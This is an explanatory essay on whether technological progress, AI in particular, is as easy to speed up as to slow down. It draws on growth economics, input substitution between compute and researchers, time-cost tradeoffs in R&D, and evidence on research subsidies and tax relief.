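# Can technological progress be sped up as easily as it can be slowed down?

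## What would it mean for speeding up and slowing down to be equally easy?

Governments, companies and funders speed up technological development with research grants, tax credits, prizes and lighter rules, and slow it down with safety reviews, taxes, bans and limits on equipment sales. People who study innovation policy mostly ask how to speed it up, but *How to impede technological progress*, an episode of New Things Under the Sun's podcast on innovation research, covers how to slow it down. A lot of energy policy, for example, slows fossil fuel innovation, and countries try to hold back their rivals' military technology. Whether the two directions are equally easy has become a practical question in artificial intelligence (AI), where people regularly respond to calls for a slowdown by saying that nobody can stop progress.

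In April 2026, Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, challenged that reply in her post *We can prevent progress! Conceptual clarity, and inspiration from the FDA*. She argues that funding, the cost of inputs and regulation all plausibly affect how quickly a technology develops. If people who call technology unstoppable deny this, they should also believe that nobody can speed it up, and few of them seem to. If they accept it, they need to explain why the same factors could speed technology up but not slow it down.

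Grace also objects to the word "progress", which usually means things getting better. Someone who says that we can't prevent progress moves from "new tools will arrive" to "new tools are good", but only the first claim matters to whether technology can be slowed down. Her main example of slowing is the FDA, the US agency that must approve new medicines. She thinks it clearly slows the pharmaceutical industry, and she considers two reasons people might not treat it as an example. They may not think of the industry as slow because they have never known it at another speed. Or they may not count the FDA because it aims at safe medicines and the slowness is a side effect. If so, she answers, the same arrangement would work for AI.

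She asks these questions without offering measurements. They make it awkward to hold that nothing slows technology while praising the subsidies that speed it up, but they don't establish that speeding up and slowing down are equally easy. A lever, meaning anything a government, company or funder can change that alters the speed of development, might work in both directions but much better in one.

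### Pace and its baseline

A technology's pace is the rate at which its capability improves, measured as a percentage or a multiple per year. Acceleration means deliberately raising the pace above what it would otherwise have been, and restraint means deliberately lowering it below that level, anywhere from a mild slowdown to a full halt.

Both definitions depend on a baseline that nobody observes. Suppose a government has funded a field for years and then withdraws the money. This is restraint compared with a world in which the funding continued, but the field may still be ahead of where it would have been if the funding had never existed. So anyone who is accelerating a technology can also restrain it at least somewhat, by ending their efforts to accelerate it.

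Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, uses "slowing down" to include reducing the overall speed of progress, as a fall in funding would, shifting effort from riskier work to other work, and halting some kinds of work until people can be confident they are safe. Shifting effort slows one line of research and speeds up another, so a claim about pace makes sense only for a specific technology.

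Development, which makes a technology work or work better, is also different from deployment, which puts it to use. Grace's list of valuable technologies that the world has held back, from nuclear power to human cloning, covers both, because she includes technologies whose "research progress or uptake" is far slower than it could be. Slowing uptake doesn't necessarily slow research, since a country that builds no reactors leaves reactor designers elsewhere free to carry on. But sales pay for research and users find faults, so a rule that restricts use can also slow development by making it less profitable.

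### What "you can't stop progress" can mean

Taken literally, the slogan means that nothing people can change, including funding, prices and rules, affects the pace of progress. Grace's challenge applies directly to this version. If changing something in one direction has no effect, changing it in the other direction should have none either, unless there is some special reason.

Efforts to speed up and slow down technology could meet different amounts of resistance. Allan Dafoe, then director of frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind, told the 80,000 Hours podcast in February 2025 that history is more than the sum of everyone's efforts. He said that a push in one direction may cause the system to push back with equal, weaker or stronger force. If restraint met full pushback and acceleration met none, that would support the sceptics' case. But somebody would have to show that this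 happens, and Dafoe's description applies to a push in any direction.

Dafoe's own worry is closer to a different claim, that people could slow technology down but won't. On his account, technology makes new things possible, and military and economic competition forces people to adopt them. Any group may ignore a new technology until another group gains an advantage by using it, and then the rest must adopt it or lose out. This claim is about people's willingness to act, so it could be true even if speeding up and slowing down were equally easy for anyone who tried. Taken to its extreme, it also counts a little against acceleration, because if rivalry already drives every developer as fast as it can go, encouragement can't speed them up, though money still might.

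Some people argue that progress can be slowed but not halted. *The future of AI is already written* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025) makes one of the strongest versions of this claim. The three work at Mechanize, a company that wants to automate the whole economy, and they hold that humanity will develop roughly the same technologies in roughly the same order whatever it chooses. Yet they grant that bans cause delay. They also say the only real choice is whether to hasten the change or wait for others to bring it about, and they end by recruiting engineers to "accelerate the inevitable". On their account, people can make technologies arrive earlier or later but have little effect on which ones arrive, and this is not an asymmetry between speeding up and slowing down.

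Grace suspects that people discussing AI risk tend to treat any force above zero as arbitrarily strong, so if a stall can't last forever, they treat it as if it would not last at all. In her 2026 post, she replies that if a full halt is out of reach, slowing a technology down a lot would generally be enough.

### Why the comparison needs ratios

One apparent asymmetry between speeding up and slowing down comes only from measuring the effect in years. If a project would take ten years, doubling its speed saves five years, while halving its speed adds ten, so slowing down looks twice as powerful.

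If an advance takes time T at the original speed, multiplying the speed by r makes the new time T/r. The change in time is T(1/r − 1), so speeding up can never save more than T, but slowing down can add any amount.

| Speed compared with the original | Years to finish | Years saved or added | Projects' worth of work done in ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 times | 2.5 | 7.5 saved | 4 |
| 2 times | 5 | 5 saved | 2 |
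| 1.25 times | 8 | 2 saved | 1.25 |
| 0.8 times | 12.5 | 2.5 added | 0.8 |
| 0.5 times | 20 | 10 added | 0.5 |
| 0.25 times | 40 | 30 added | 0.25 |

The last column has the opposite bias: it makes speeding up look twice as powerful as slowing down. Over a fixed ten years, doubling the speed gains a whole project's worth of work, while halving it loses half a project's worth. Percentages have the same bias, since doubling is a 100 per cent rise and halving is a 50 per cent fall.

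Comparing speeds as ratios avoids both illusions. Doubling and halving are the same size because one exactly undoes the other. (The logarithm of r is about +0.69 for doubling and −0.69 for halving.) Comparisons of acceleration with restraint should therefore set a doubling against a halving, or a 25 per cent increase against a 20 per cent cut.

For compound growth, twice the pace means making the same gain in half the time. If a technology's capability doubles every year, then at twice the pace it doubles every six months and quadruples in a year. At half the pace it doubles every two years, which is growth of about 41 per cent a year.

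On this scale, a complete halt is a ratio of zero, and its opposite is infinite speed, which nobody thinks a subsidy can achieve. People who say "you can slow it but never stop it" are therefore holding restraint to a standard that no one applies to acceleration. If anything, the available range favours restraint, because a laboratory can stop work for a year by closing, while no laboratory can finish all its work at once.

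The convention compares how easy speeding up and slowing down are, but it doesn't determine how much each matters. A patient waiting for a drug ten years away is right to count in years, and halving the speed of progress would add ten years to the wait, while doubling it would save five.

### Four measures of ease

"Easy" is also too vague. At least four things can make it easy or hard to change the pace of technological progress, and speeding up may be easier than slowing down in one of these respects but harder in another.

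The most basic measure is how much the pace of progress changes in response to a given change in a lever such as funding. Economists express this as an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity that follows a one per cent change in another. If the elasticity of a field's pace with respect to funding is a constant 0.5, doubling the budget multiplies the pace by about 1.41 and halving the budget divides it by the same amount, so the response is symmetrical. If doubling the budget multiplied the pace by only 1.2, while halving it still divided the pace by 1.41, slowing down would be easier by this measure. Some levers, such as a licensing rule, are either in place or not, so the fair comparison is between imposing the rule and repealing it.

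Cost here means what it takes to change the pace of progress by a given ratio, and it should include losses to people other than those making the change. A subsidy appears in a government's budget, while a ban barely does and a tax brings in revenue. But bans and taxes also cause firms to lose sales and customers to go without products, so counting only public spending would make slowing progress seem to cost almost nothing.

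Another measure is the number of actors who must agree. One rich funder can speed up a whole field without anybody's permission, while a developer who stops work removes at most its own contribution, some of which rivals may replace. Within a country, slowing down can take fewer actors than speeding up, since a builder may need a dozen permits and an objector needs only one of them to be refused. Actors can also agree without a treaty. Grace points out that the whole world coordinates on eating barely any sand because almost nobody wants to.

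Finally, an effect may last or fade. Dafoe's example of fading is the recovery of Germany and Japan, which rebounded within a decade of the Second World War and returned to something like their earlier path of growth. They were catching up after destruction, but a deliberate slowdown might also be followed by catch-up. Acceleration might fade too, though this possibility gets less attention. One of the objections to slowing AI down that Grace collected is that a burst of speed now might force correspondingly slower progress later.

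These measures help show where people disagree about AI. A common answer to Grace is that AI differs from the technologies people have held back before, because the danger is hard for the public to see, stopping would be very expensive, and many countries would have to act together and fast. These objections concern willingness, cost and agreement, and all of them could be true even if cutting the funding or the supply of chips would slow AI down.

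### Unstoppable, or easily blocked?

Two popular beliefs about whether progress is easier to speed up or slow down contradict each other. A speaker in Asterisk's magazine conversation *The EA progress studies war is here and it's a constructive dialogue* describes both, while admitting to oversimplifying. Effective altruists, who try to work out how to do the most good and worry a great deal about catastrophes, tend to see progress as "barreling ahead and almost unstoppable". The progress community, whose members want more invention and growth, sees it as fragile and in need of constant protection. According to the speaker, effective altruists hope at best to slow progress "a tiny bit" and so gain a decade or two. But that is a large change for a technology ten years away, since a decade's delay would halve the speed of progress towards it.

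The argument that technological progress is unstoppable is stronger than the slogan suggests. Barnett and colleagues base much of it on simultaneous discovery. In 1886, Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently discovered the same way of smelting aluminium. On 14 February 1876, lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for almost identical telephones. They argue that once the prerequisites exist, somebody takes the next step, so losing any one inventor delays progress very little. They add that societies can readily give up a technology when a substitute works nearly as well, as coal and gas do for nuclear power, but that restraint fails when the technology is unique and brings a quick military or economic advantage.

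This is good evidence about single inventors, but much weaker evidence about measures that affect every inventor at once. Their own AI example shows this difference. They infer that the computing power to train a model like OpenAI's GPT-4 became available around 2020, and OpenAI trained GPT-4 two years later. If prerequisites determine when a technology arrives, then changing the supply of those prerequisites changes the date, and can make it earlier or later.

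The opposing view is that modern societies block far more easily than they build. Carl Benedikt Frey of Oxford, discussing his book *How Progress Ends* in Chicago Booth's *Why Human Progress Is Not Inevitable*, warns that progress can reverse when entrenched institutions keep out new ideas. Roots of Progress' *Who regulates the regulators?* describes how this can happen without anyone intending it. After something very bad happens, a review process is set up that works at first but later obstructs research that carries little danger. The essay gives the example of institutional review boards, the committees that vet research on human subjects. Doctors could give aspirin for a heart attack without asking anyone, but a board could intervene once researchers wanted to record the outcomes systematically. The essay quotes an estimate by the blogger Scott Alexander that the boards save a handful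 of lives a year, cause between 10,000 and 100,000 deaths, and cost $1.6 billion. The tenfold range shows how rough the estimate is, but if even the low end is close to right, the boards are very effective at slowing research.

The two beliefs conflict less than they seem to. Review boards and entrenched institutions block things where they have authority, in one country or one profession. A government can keep out a drug or a power station for decades while firms abroad go on improving both. But Barnett and colleagues ask whether the entire world will go without a technology, and they allow that delaying it or regulating its use may be possible. Luke Drago, co-founder of the start-up Workshop Labs, goes further in *Technocalvinism*. He rejects total technological determinism and argues that people can still choose which technologies to develop before others, which would give them some say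 over the order of arrival as well as the date.

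## How does research respond to more or less of what it needs?

Growth economists have a standard formula for how fast a technology improves, given the people, equipment and money devoted to it. In the formula's simplest form, progress is as easy to speed up as to slow down. This changes when research needs several inputs and an intervention affects the supply of only one. Slowing progress is then easier than speeding it up if researchers can't replace that input with others, and harder if they can.

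### The research law

Let A stand for the level of a technology, such as the number of transistors on a chip or the yield of a field of corn. Research effort, R, is the combined people, equipment and money working to improve it, adjusted for prices. The law is:

growth rate of A = θ × R^λ ÷ A^β

The growth rate of A is the technology's pace, and θ (theta) is a constant for the field.

In the growth models of the early 1990s, the growth rate rose in proportion to the number of researchers, so an economy that permanently doubled its researchers would permanently grow twice as fast. Jones (1995) argued in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth* that the record of industrialised economies contradicts this, and proposed a modified model. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017) found in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* that US research effort had risen 23-fold since the 1930s, while productivity growth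 had stayed roughly level or fallen.

The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much the pace of progress rises with research effort at a given moment. If λ is 1, twice the effort gives twice the pace. It is probably lower, because some of the added researchers will duplicate others' work, as Charles Jones explains in *Growth and Ideas*. At 0.75, a value that Bloom and colleagues use to test their results, twice the effort gives 1.68 times the pace. Economists have not agreed on a figure, and at least one has considered a λ above 1, because researchers also help each other.

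The other exponent, β (beta), measures how much harder new ideas are to find as the technology advances. *Growth and Ideas* compares this to fishing in a pond stocked with only 100 fish, where each catch makes the next one harder. The best-known case is Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years. Bloom and colleagues found that keeping up this pace took 18 times as much research effort in 2014 as in 1971. They put β for chips at 0.2, which means that each doubling of chip density raised the effort needed for the next one by about 15 per cent. They put it at 3.4 for the US economy as a whole, which means that each doubling of productivity raises the effort needed to keep up the same growth rate more than tenfold. Their figures for crops vary widely, and on one measure cotton research became more productive over time.

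Both exponents apply equally to increases and decreases. Because λ is a constant elasticity, doubling effort multiplies the pace of progress by 2^λ, and halving effort divides it by the same amount. When researchers duplicate each other's work, doubling their number less than doubles the pace. Halving their number also cuts the pace by less than half, because some of the researchers lost were repeating work that others still do.

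Raising and lowering effort also have symmetric effects when ideas get harder to find. If effort would otherwise have stayed constant, doubling it takes the field through the same series of advances 2^λ times as fast, and halving it slows the field by the same factor. If effort would otherwise have grown steadily, a permanent change in it eventually shifts the level of the technology without changing its long-run growth rate, and equal proportional increases and decreases in effort shift that level by equal proportions. Erdil and Besiroglu's *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (2023) uses a ratio of λ to β of about 0.32 for US productivity, taken from Bloom and colleagues' published article. At that ratio, permanently doubling research effort would eventually leave productivity about 25 per cent higher than it would have been, and halving effort would leave it about 20 per cent lower, a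 factor of about 1.25 in each case.

The law applies the same λ to increases and cuts in research effort, but this is an assumption, because Bloom and colleagues drew their figures from decades in which effort was mostly rising. They also expect λ to be lower for sudden changes than for gradual ones. Doubling a field within a year would lead to duplicated work and a shortage of talented people, which a slower expansion would partly avoid. A sudden cut doesn't require finding and training new researchers. So over a year or two, slowing progress may well be easier than the law implies, even if speeding it up is no harder than slowing it over a decade.

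*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) applies the same law to AI. There, A is algorithmic efficiency, the inverse of the computing power needed to train a model to a given level of ability. By one simple measure, better algorithms cut the training needed to match GPT-2, a 2019 model from OpenAI, by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. Unlike better corn, better AI also helps with the research, so a higher A adds to R. This feedback strengthens the effect of either a boost or a slowdown in research, because each changes how soon more capable assistants arrive.

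### When one input runs short

The law has a single quantity for effort, but a laboratory buys many things. AI companies mainly need researchers and compute, the computing power used to train, test and run AI systems. The elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), measures how easily one input can replace another. With K for equipment and L for labour, and equal weight on each, economists usually combine them like this:

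R = (½K^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1) ÷ σ

(At a σ of exactly 1 the formula breaks down, and its limit is the square root of K × L.)

In this example, equipment and labour both start at one unit, so R starts at 1. λ is also 1, so the pace changes in proportion to R. Only the equipment then changes.

If σ is 0.5, then ρ is −1 and the formula becomes R = 1 ÷ (½/K + ½/L). With ten times the equipment, R is 1 ÷ (0.05 + 0.5), or 1.8. With a tenth of the equipment, R is 1 ÷ (5 + 0.5), or 0.18, which makes research 5.5 times slower.

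If σ is 2, then ρ is ½ and R is (½√K + ½√L)². Starting from K = L = 1, multiplying equipment (K) by ten raises R to (1.58 + 0.5)², or 4.3, while cutting it to a tenth lowers R to (0.16 + 0.5)², or 0.43, which makes research 2.3 times slower.

| Elasticity of substitution | Ten times the equipment | A tenth of the equipment | Unlimited equipment | No equipment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (fixed proportions) | no faster | 10 times slower | no faster | research stops |
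| 0.5 | 1.8 times faster | 5.5 times slower | 2 times faster | research stops |
| 1 | 3.2 times faster | 3.2 times slower | no limit | research stops |
| 2 | 4.3 times faster | 2.3 times slower | no limit | a quarter of the pace |
| Infinite (perfect substitutes) | 5.5 times faster | 1.8 times slower | no limit | half the pace |

When the elasticity of substitution is below 1, the scarcer input is a bottleneck, which limits the pace of research however much the laboratory has of everything else. If biologists get ten times as many microscopes, most of the microscopes will go unused, and if they lose nine microscopes in ten, most of the biologists will be idle. When the elasticity is above 1, biologists who lose their microscopes find other ways to work, and extra microscopes can do much of what extra biologists would have done. In every row, the factor by which ten times the equipment speeds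 research up and the factor by which a tenth of it slows research down multiply to ten, so anything that makes acceleration easier in this example makes restraint harder by the same proportion.

The differences in the table come from the size of the change. If σ is 0.5, raising equipment by 10 per cent makes research 4.8 per cent faster, and dividing it by the same factor makes research 5 per cent slower. Cunningham and colleagues show that when a company chooses the cheapest mix of inputs, the elasticity of effort with respect to any one input equals that input's share of spending. If a company spends half its research budget on compute, one per cent more compute raises effort by about half a per cent, and one per cent less lowers it by about the same amount, whatever σ is. How easily other inputs can replace compute therefore matters much more for a large change, such as a chip embargo,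 than for a small one.

The value of σ matters much less when the whole budget changes. With ten times the equipment and ten times the labour, R is ten, and with a tenth of both it is a tenth, whatever the value of σ. Gaining or losing a general research grant is close to this case if the laboratory can hire and buy freely at steady prices, but often it can't. If the supply of trained researchers is fixed, more money mostly raises their pay, while less money still leads some of them to go elsewhere.

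The more essential inputs research has, the easier it is to slow down relative to speeding it up. Suppose it needs five equally important inputs and the elasticity of substitution, σ, is 0.5. Ten times as much of one input makes research only 1.2 times faster, but a tenth as much makes it 2.8 times slower. Someone who wants to speed the field up must therefore supply more of all five, while someone who wants to slow it down can restrict whichever is easiest. For AI, Cunningham and colleagues list several possible bottlenecks: human researchers, data, and compute for experiments, for training and for running AI models as research assistants.

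Parts of the research itself can also be bottlenecks. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models AI research as a set of tasks with a σ between 0 and 1, so doing some tasks very well can't make up for doing the rest slowly. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of a model that needs two computing processes, whose costs are added together. If AI improves only one, overall efficiency rises quickly for a while and then stalls.

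Restraint is not easier from every starting point. The example begins with labour and equipment in balance, but a laboratory that already has ten times as much equipment as it can use well loses little when the surplus is removed. At a σ of 0.5, going from ten units back to one makes it 1.8 times slower, which exactly reverses the gain from adding them. An input in large surplus is therefore a poor target for restraint, at least until the surplus is gone.

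Substitution also takes time. A company that loses its chips this month can't redesign its research by next month, though within a few years it might learn to rely on smaller experiments or better theory. If σ is low at first and rises later, a restriction slows research most at the beginning, and its effect then gradually weakens. A sudden gift of equipment also takes time to speed up research, because researchers must learn how to use it.

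### Time that money can't buy

Some research steps take a fixed amount of time, however much effort goes into them. A project might need six months of work, which more staff can speed up, and six months of waiting for a test to run. Ten times the effort cuts the work to 0.6 months and the whole project to 6.6, so it finishes 1.8 times as fast. A tenth of the effort stretches the work to 60 months and the project to 66, so it takes 5.5 times as long. These are the same numbers as for a σ of 0.5, and for the same reason, since time is an input that nobody can increase.

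Scherer (1966), in *Time-Cost Tradeoffs in Uncertain Empirical Research Projects*, calculated how much more it costs to hurry research when nobody knows which idea will succeed. In one of his examples, a team has ten ideas, each with a 20 per cent chance of working, and each takes one period, say a year, to try. The chance that at least one works is 89 per cent. If the team tries them one at a time and stops at the first success, it will need on average about 4.5 trials and 4.5 years. If it tries five at once, and the other five only if those fail, it will need on average about 6.6 trials but only 1.3 years. If it tries all ten at once, it will need ten trials and one year.

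The team's first 50 per cent increase in spending makes the project 3.4 times faster, and another 50 per cent makes it only 1.3 times faster. Spending more than that doesn't speed it up further, because a trial takes a year. Scherer showed that cost also rises faster and faster as time shrinks when the ideas differ in cost or promise and when the team learns from its failures, though he identified some possible exceptions.

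Once a project runs only one trial at a time, slowing it further saves no money and can cost more. Scherer (2011), in *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited*, recalls General Bernard Schriever, who ran the US Air Force's ballistic missile programme, insisting that the quickest approach was also the cheapest. Scherer thinks Schriever had in mind what he calls the overhead effect, in which a project that takes longer spends more on managers and buildings. He also retells an example from the economist Richard Nelson, in which an air force develops a fighter without knowing which design is good. Building two prototypes instead of one cuts the expected time from 58 months to 50.8 and the expected cost from $90 million to $88 million, because the better chance of finding a good design saves more than the extra prototype costs. Building more than two saves further time but raises the cost, and no number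 of prototypes can bring the total below 40 months, because building and testing take 20 months and finishing even a good design takes another 20.

A funder who underfunds a project may get less progress per dollar as well as less progress overall, because of overheads and false starts. In *Applications of a Parsimonious Model of Development Programs' Costs and Schedules*, Lee, DeZwarte and colleagues (2014) offer planners a method for estimating how a programme's cost and schedule change when its funding falls below plan.

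There is little evidence from real projects because, as Scherer pointed out in 1966, nobody can run the same project twice at different speeds. Mansfield, Rapoport and colleagues (1971) gathered data on the trade-off between time and cost for 29 product innovations. Teece (2008) estimated it for 20 projects that set up factories abroad using American technology, and found that going faster cost more. Cutting the time by a given percentage raised costs by a larger percentage for large projects and for technology that nobody had yet sold commercially. If the same is true of research, speeding it up raises costs most at the frontier, which is where people who want faster progress most want it.

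Software has an even less encouraging rule. Frederick Brooks, who had managed the development of an IBM operating system, wrote in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975) that adding people to a late software project makes it later. The people doing the work have to stop to train the newcomers, and there are more pairs of people to coordinate, 45 in a team of 10 and 190 in a team of 20. Brooks admitted that he was oversimplifying outrageously. Where his law holds, λ is negative for a while, but removing people at random doesn't speed the project up either, because they take their knowledge of it with them. A large change of staff in either direction then slows the work, so in the short run there are many ways to slow a project and few to speed it up.

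Many of the slow steps in AI involve construction. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, estimates that each tenfold increase in a company's compute adds about a year to the time between planning a new model and releasing it. Renting chips takes almost no time, and buying tens of thousands takes about half a year. A new data centre takes one to two years, and a new cutting-edge chip factory takes four to five. Money and determination can shorten some of these times. The company xAI built its Colossus data centre in 122 days, while a typical project of that size takes up to two years. Epoch AI acknowledges that there is little evidence on how much time further spending would save.

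A government could turn off a data centre in an afternoon, but only measures that stop the use of existing machines can slow progress this quickly. Blocking new construction takes about as long to have an effect as building more does. Chips already installed keep working, and a cancelled factory would not have produced anything for four or five years.

Essential inputs and fixed steps also explain why the pace of research can fall to zero but can't rise without limit. Research stops if it loses any one essential input. For it to become infinitely fast, every step in the longest unavoidable chain would have to take no time. The lower rows of the table are an exception because they cover cases where researchers can replace what they lose. Taking away one input entirely still leaves them with a quarter or half of their old pace, and stopping research would require restricting the substitutes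 as well.

### Can AI companies replace chips with researchers?

How much a large cut in compute would slow AI therefore depends heavily on σ for compute and labour. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to estimate σ from the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They reasoned that a company trying to keep costs down will use more compute per researcher when researchers' pay rises relative to the price of compute. The elasticity, σ, is the percentage by which compute per researcher rises when this relative pay rises by one per cent.

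The baseline estimate of the elasticity of substitution is 2.58, which makes compute and labour strong substitutes. But larger models may need larger experiments, since a trick that works on a small model can fail on a big one. A second version of the analysis therefore replaces compute with the number of experiments a company can run at close to the scale of its largest models. This number is the company's research compute divided by its training compute, adjusted for how well small experiments predict large ones. The estimate then falls to −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, the value at which extra researchers add nothing without extra experiments.

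In the two-input example, a σ of 2.58 would make research 4.6 times faster with ten times the compute and 2.2 times slower with a tenth of it. A σ of zero would make research no faster with ten times the experiments and ten times slower with a tenth of them. The first estimate therefore suggests that research is easier to speed up than to slow down, while the second suggests the opposite about as strongly as the formula allows.

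The companies' purchases support both conclusions, depending on whether the useful unit is a computation or an experiment. Over the decade, a unit of computation became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay, and the companies devoted a growing share of their spending to it. When buyers spend a larger share of their budget on a good as it gets cheaper, they are substituting it for something else. But the largest models grew so fast that the price of a single experiment at close to their scale rose faster than pay. Buyers who spend a growing share of their budget on a good that is getting more expensive probably can't do without it.

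Whitfill and Wu don't say which version is right. They consider the baseline's data relatively better, but if the baseline were the correct model, accounting for the size of training runs shouldn't have changed its estimate, and the estimate collapsed. Both versions rest on only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. The figures for research compute are the weakest part, because the researchers took a news report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024 and applied that fraction to every company in every year.

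A wrong fraction would do no harm if it were always wrong by the same factor, but a fraction that changed over the decade could distort both estimates. This is especially damaging to the version with experiments, because a constant fraction means a constant number of experiments, and it is hard to estimate the effect of an input from data in which it never changes. Whitfill and Wu concede that their estimate of the fraction "could be badly wrong". Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used 90 per cent of its research and development compute in 2024 for experiments and 10 per cent for final training runs. That ratio of nine to one is far from Whitfill and Wu's one to three, though the two sources may define research differently.

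The baseline estimate is also fragile. It stays well above 1 when Whitfill and Wu leave out 2024 or use only DeepMind, but falls to 1.49 when they use only the years from 2020. When they calculate the price of compute differently, it drops to 0.89, which implies complements rather than substitutes. They describe the results of their checks as qualitatively similar, but that description doesn't fit the 0.89 estimate well. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive, which seems right. We can't yet tell from them whether compute would be more useful for speeding AI up or for slowing it down.

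In the version with experiments, the damage from a cut in compute depends on how the company divides what it has left, even if σ is zero. If a company loses nine-tenths of its compute but keeps training models as large as before, it can run only a tenth as many experiments at that scale, and its research on algorithms nearly stops. If it shrinks its largest models by the same factor, it can run as many experiments at the new scale as it did at the old one. Its algorithms would then keep improving at the old rate, though its models would be worse because they had less training.

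Cunningham and colleagues suggest three ways AI companies could measure how research progress depends on labour and compute. The companies could give research teams randomly chosen amounts of each and compare the results, which would be expensive. They could do this more cheaply by using AI models in place of the human labour. The cheapest option would be to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or twice as much of both. To compare speeding up with slowing down, someone would also need to ask the managers about halving these inputs.

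## How much does public money speed up innovation?

A government can influence a field's research effort only indirectly, by setting a budget, and some of that money goes to things other than research. The best studies find that subsidies lead to more research and more patents, in some cases far more, but few studies measure whether the technology arrives sooner.

### Why companies do too little research

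When a company discovers something useful, other firms can copy it or build on it without paying for the research. Economists call this free benefit a spillover. Companies weigh only their own gains, so they turn down research that would be worth doing for society as a whole. *A Toolkit of Policies to Promote Innovation* (Bloom, Van Reenen and Williams, 2019) cites an estimate from three decades of data on American firms that research returns about 60 per cent to society but only about 15 per cent to the firm that pays for it. A company that can earn 20 per cent by building a warehouse will skip research that earns it 15 per cent. If a government paid a little over a quarter of the research cost, the company's return on its own money would pass 20 per cent and it would go ahead.

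Research on hybrid corn is an extreme case. In 1958, the economist Zvi Griliches calculated that it was returning 700 per cent a year. Almost all of this went to consumers rather than seed producers, through lower prices and bigger harvests. Griliches knew that he had picked a successful project, so his figure does not show the return on research in general, which includes failures.

Companies can also do too much research. A firm may spend billions on a drug barely better than a rival's, because even a small improvement can capture nearly the whole market. But studies have consistently found that the benefits of research to others outweigh this waste. Companies also struggle to raise money for research, since a bank can't repossess an idea and an investor who hears it in detail might steal it.

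### From the budget to the laboratory

A government grant may pay for research that a company would have funded anyway, freeing the company's own money for something else. Economists call this crowding out. Bloom, Van Reenen and Williams describe a study that compared academics who narrowly won a large US medical research grant with others who narrowly missed one. The winners published only about one more paper over five years, an increase of 7 per cent, probably because many of the losers found money elsewhere.

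Even when public money adds to research spending, it may go towards paying the same researchers more. Goolsbee (1998) notes in *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?* that most research spending is pay. The supply of scientists responds only weakly to pay, so when a government spends more, much of the increase goes into higher salaries. Using survey data on wages, he found that federal research spending raised scientists' pay significantly, especially in fields close to defence, such as physics and aeronautical engineering. He concluded that the usual estimates of how well research policy works may be 30 to 50 per cent too high because they leave out this rise in pay.

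When federal spending raises engineers' pay, firms that receive no public money have to match it. Postrel, in *rerouting the pork barrel*, quotes Goolsbee's example of computer manufacturers, whose research costs go up when electrical engineers' wages rise. Mining and civil engineers, whose work had little to do with defence, didn't get the same rises.

*Should the Government Subsidize Supply or Demand in the Market for Scientists and Engineers?* (Romer, 2001) argues that paying for more research may achieve little unless the number of scientists grows too. Immigrants can add to that number fairly quickly, and students can train for the better-paid jobs over several years. Laboratories can also buy more equipment.

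A subsidy can also draw scientists from other fields. This speeds up the subsidised technology at the expense of the others, so it may add nothing to the economy as a whole. A small field can probably grow this way without raising pay much, because it needs only a tiny share of the country's scientists. Goolsbee's estimate, which concerns federal research spending in general, may therefore understate the effect of a programme aimed at one narrow technology.

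### What the strongest studies found

Governments try to fund promising work, which would probably have done well without the money. Comparing funded and unfunded projects therefore makes subsidies look more effective than they are. The most convincing studies focus on firms or fields that received more money almost by chance.

Britain gives companies tax relief on their research, and it gives smaller companies more. In August 2008 the government doubled the size limits for the more generous rate, raising the limit on assets from €43 million to €86 million. In *Do Tax Incentives for Research Increase Firm Innovation?*, Dechezleprêtre, Einiö and colleagues (2022) compared companies just under the new limit with companies just over it. The two groups had looked alike before the change, and no other programme used that limit. Afterwards, companies under the new limit filed about 76 per cent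 more patents, and the effect lasted at least seven years.

The percentage is large partly because these companies patented so little. They had averaged 0.066 patents a year, and the gain was about 0.05, or one more patent a year for every 20 companies. But asset size was only one of the tests for the better rate, so many companies under the limit didn't qualify, and the effect on those that did must have been larger. Allowing for this, Dechezleprêtre and colleagues estimate that a one per cent fall in the cost of research raised patenting by about 3.9 per cent, and they can rule out a figure below 2 per cent. Most other studies find that a one per cent fall in the cost of research raises the amount of research by between 1 and 2 per cent.

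Dechezleprêtre and colleagues think the British companies responded so strongly because they were short of cash. The effect appeared only in industries where companies hold little cash relative to their capital, so a rich company would probably respond much less. Tax relief also tempts companies to relabel ordinary spending as research. After a tax change in China, relabelling accounted for about 30 per cent of the extra research reported. It is an unlikely explanation for the British result, because patents rose too. The rise in patents also suggests that wages didn't absorb all the money, and Dechezleprêtre and colleagues add that inventors can move to Britain from abroad, which would limit wage rises.

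The paper is less clear about how much research each pound of tax relief bought. It gives about £2 in one place and £1.30 in another, while its yearly totals, £962 million of relief and £2,250 million of extra research, work out at £2.34. Any of these figures would mean the relief added more research than it cost. Companies working on similar technologies also patented more, but only in technologies with fewer than about 200 firms, where one firm's research is large enough to have a visible effect on the others.

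Grants to small firms show a similar pattern. The US Department of Energy ranks applicants to its small-business research programme and funds those at the top. In *Financing Innovation*, Howell (2017) compared firms just above the cut-off with firms just below it, using data from 1995 to 2013 from the department's offices for fossil energy and for efficiency and renewables. A first-phase grant roughly doubled a firm's chance of raising venture capital, an increase that the National Academies put at nine percentage points. It also raised the firm's revenue, and raised its patents, weighted by how often later patents cited them, by at least 30 per cent. The effects were strongest for firms with the least access to money.

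In NBER's *Mechanisms and Impacts of Innovation Policy*, Howell reports that the programme's larger second-phase grants had no measurable effect beyond a small increase in patents. Almost 40 per cent of first-phase winners never applied for the second phase, and she found signs that the stronger firms were less likely to apply. Doubling the programme's budget by making the grants bigger would therefore be unlikely to double its results.

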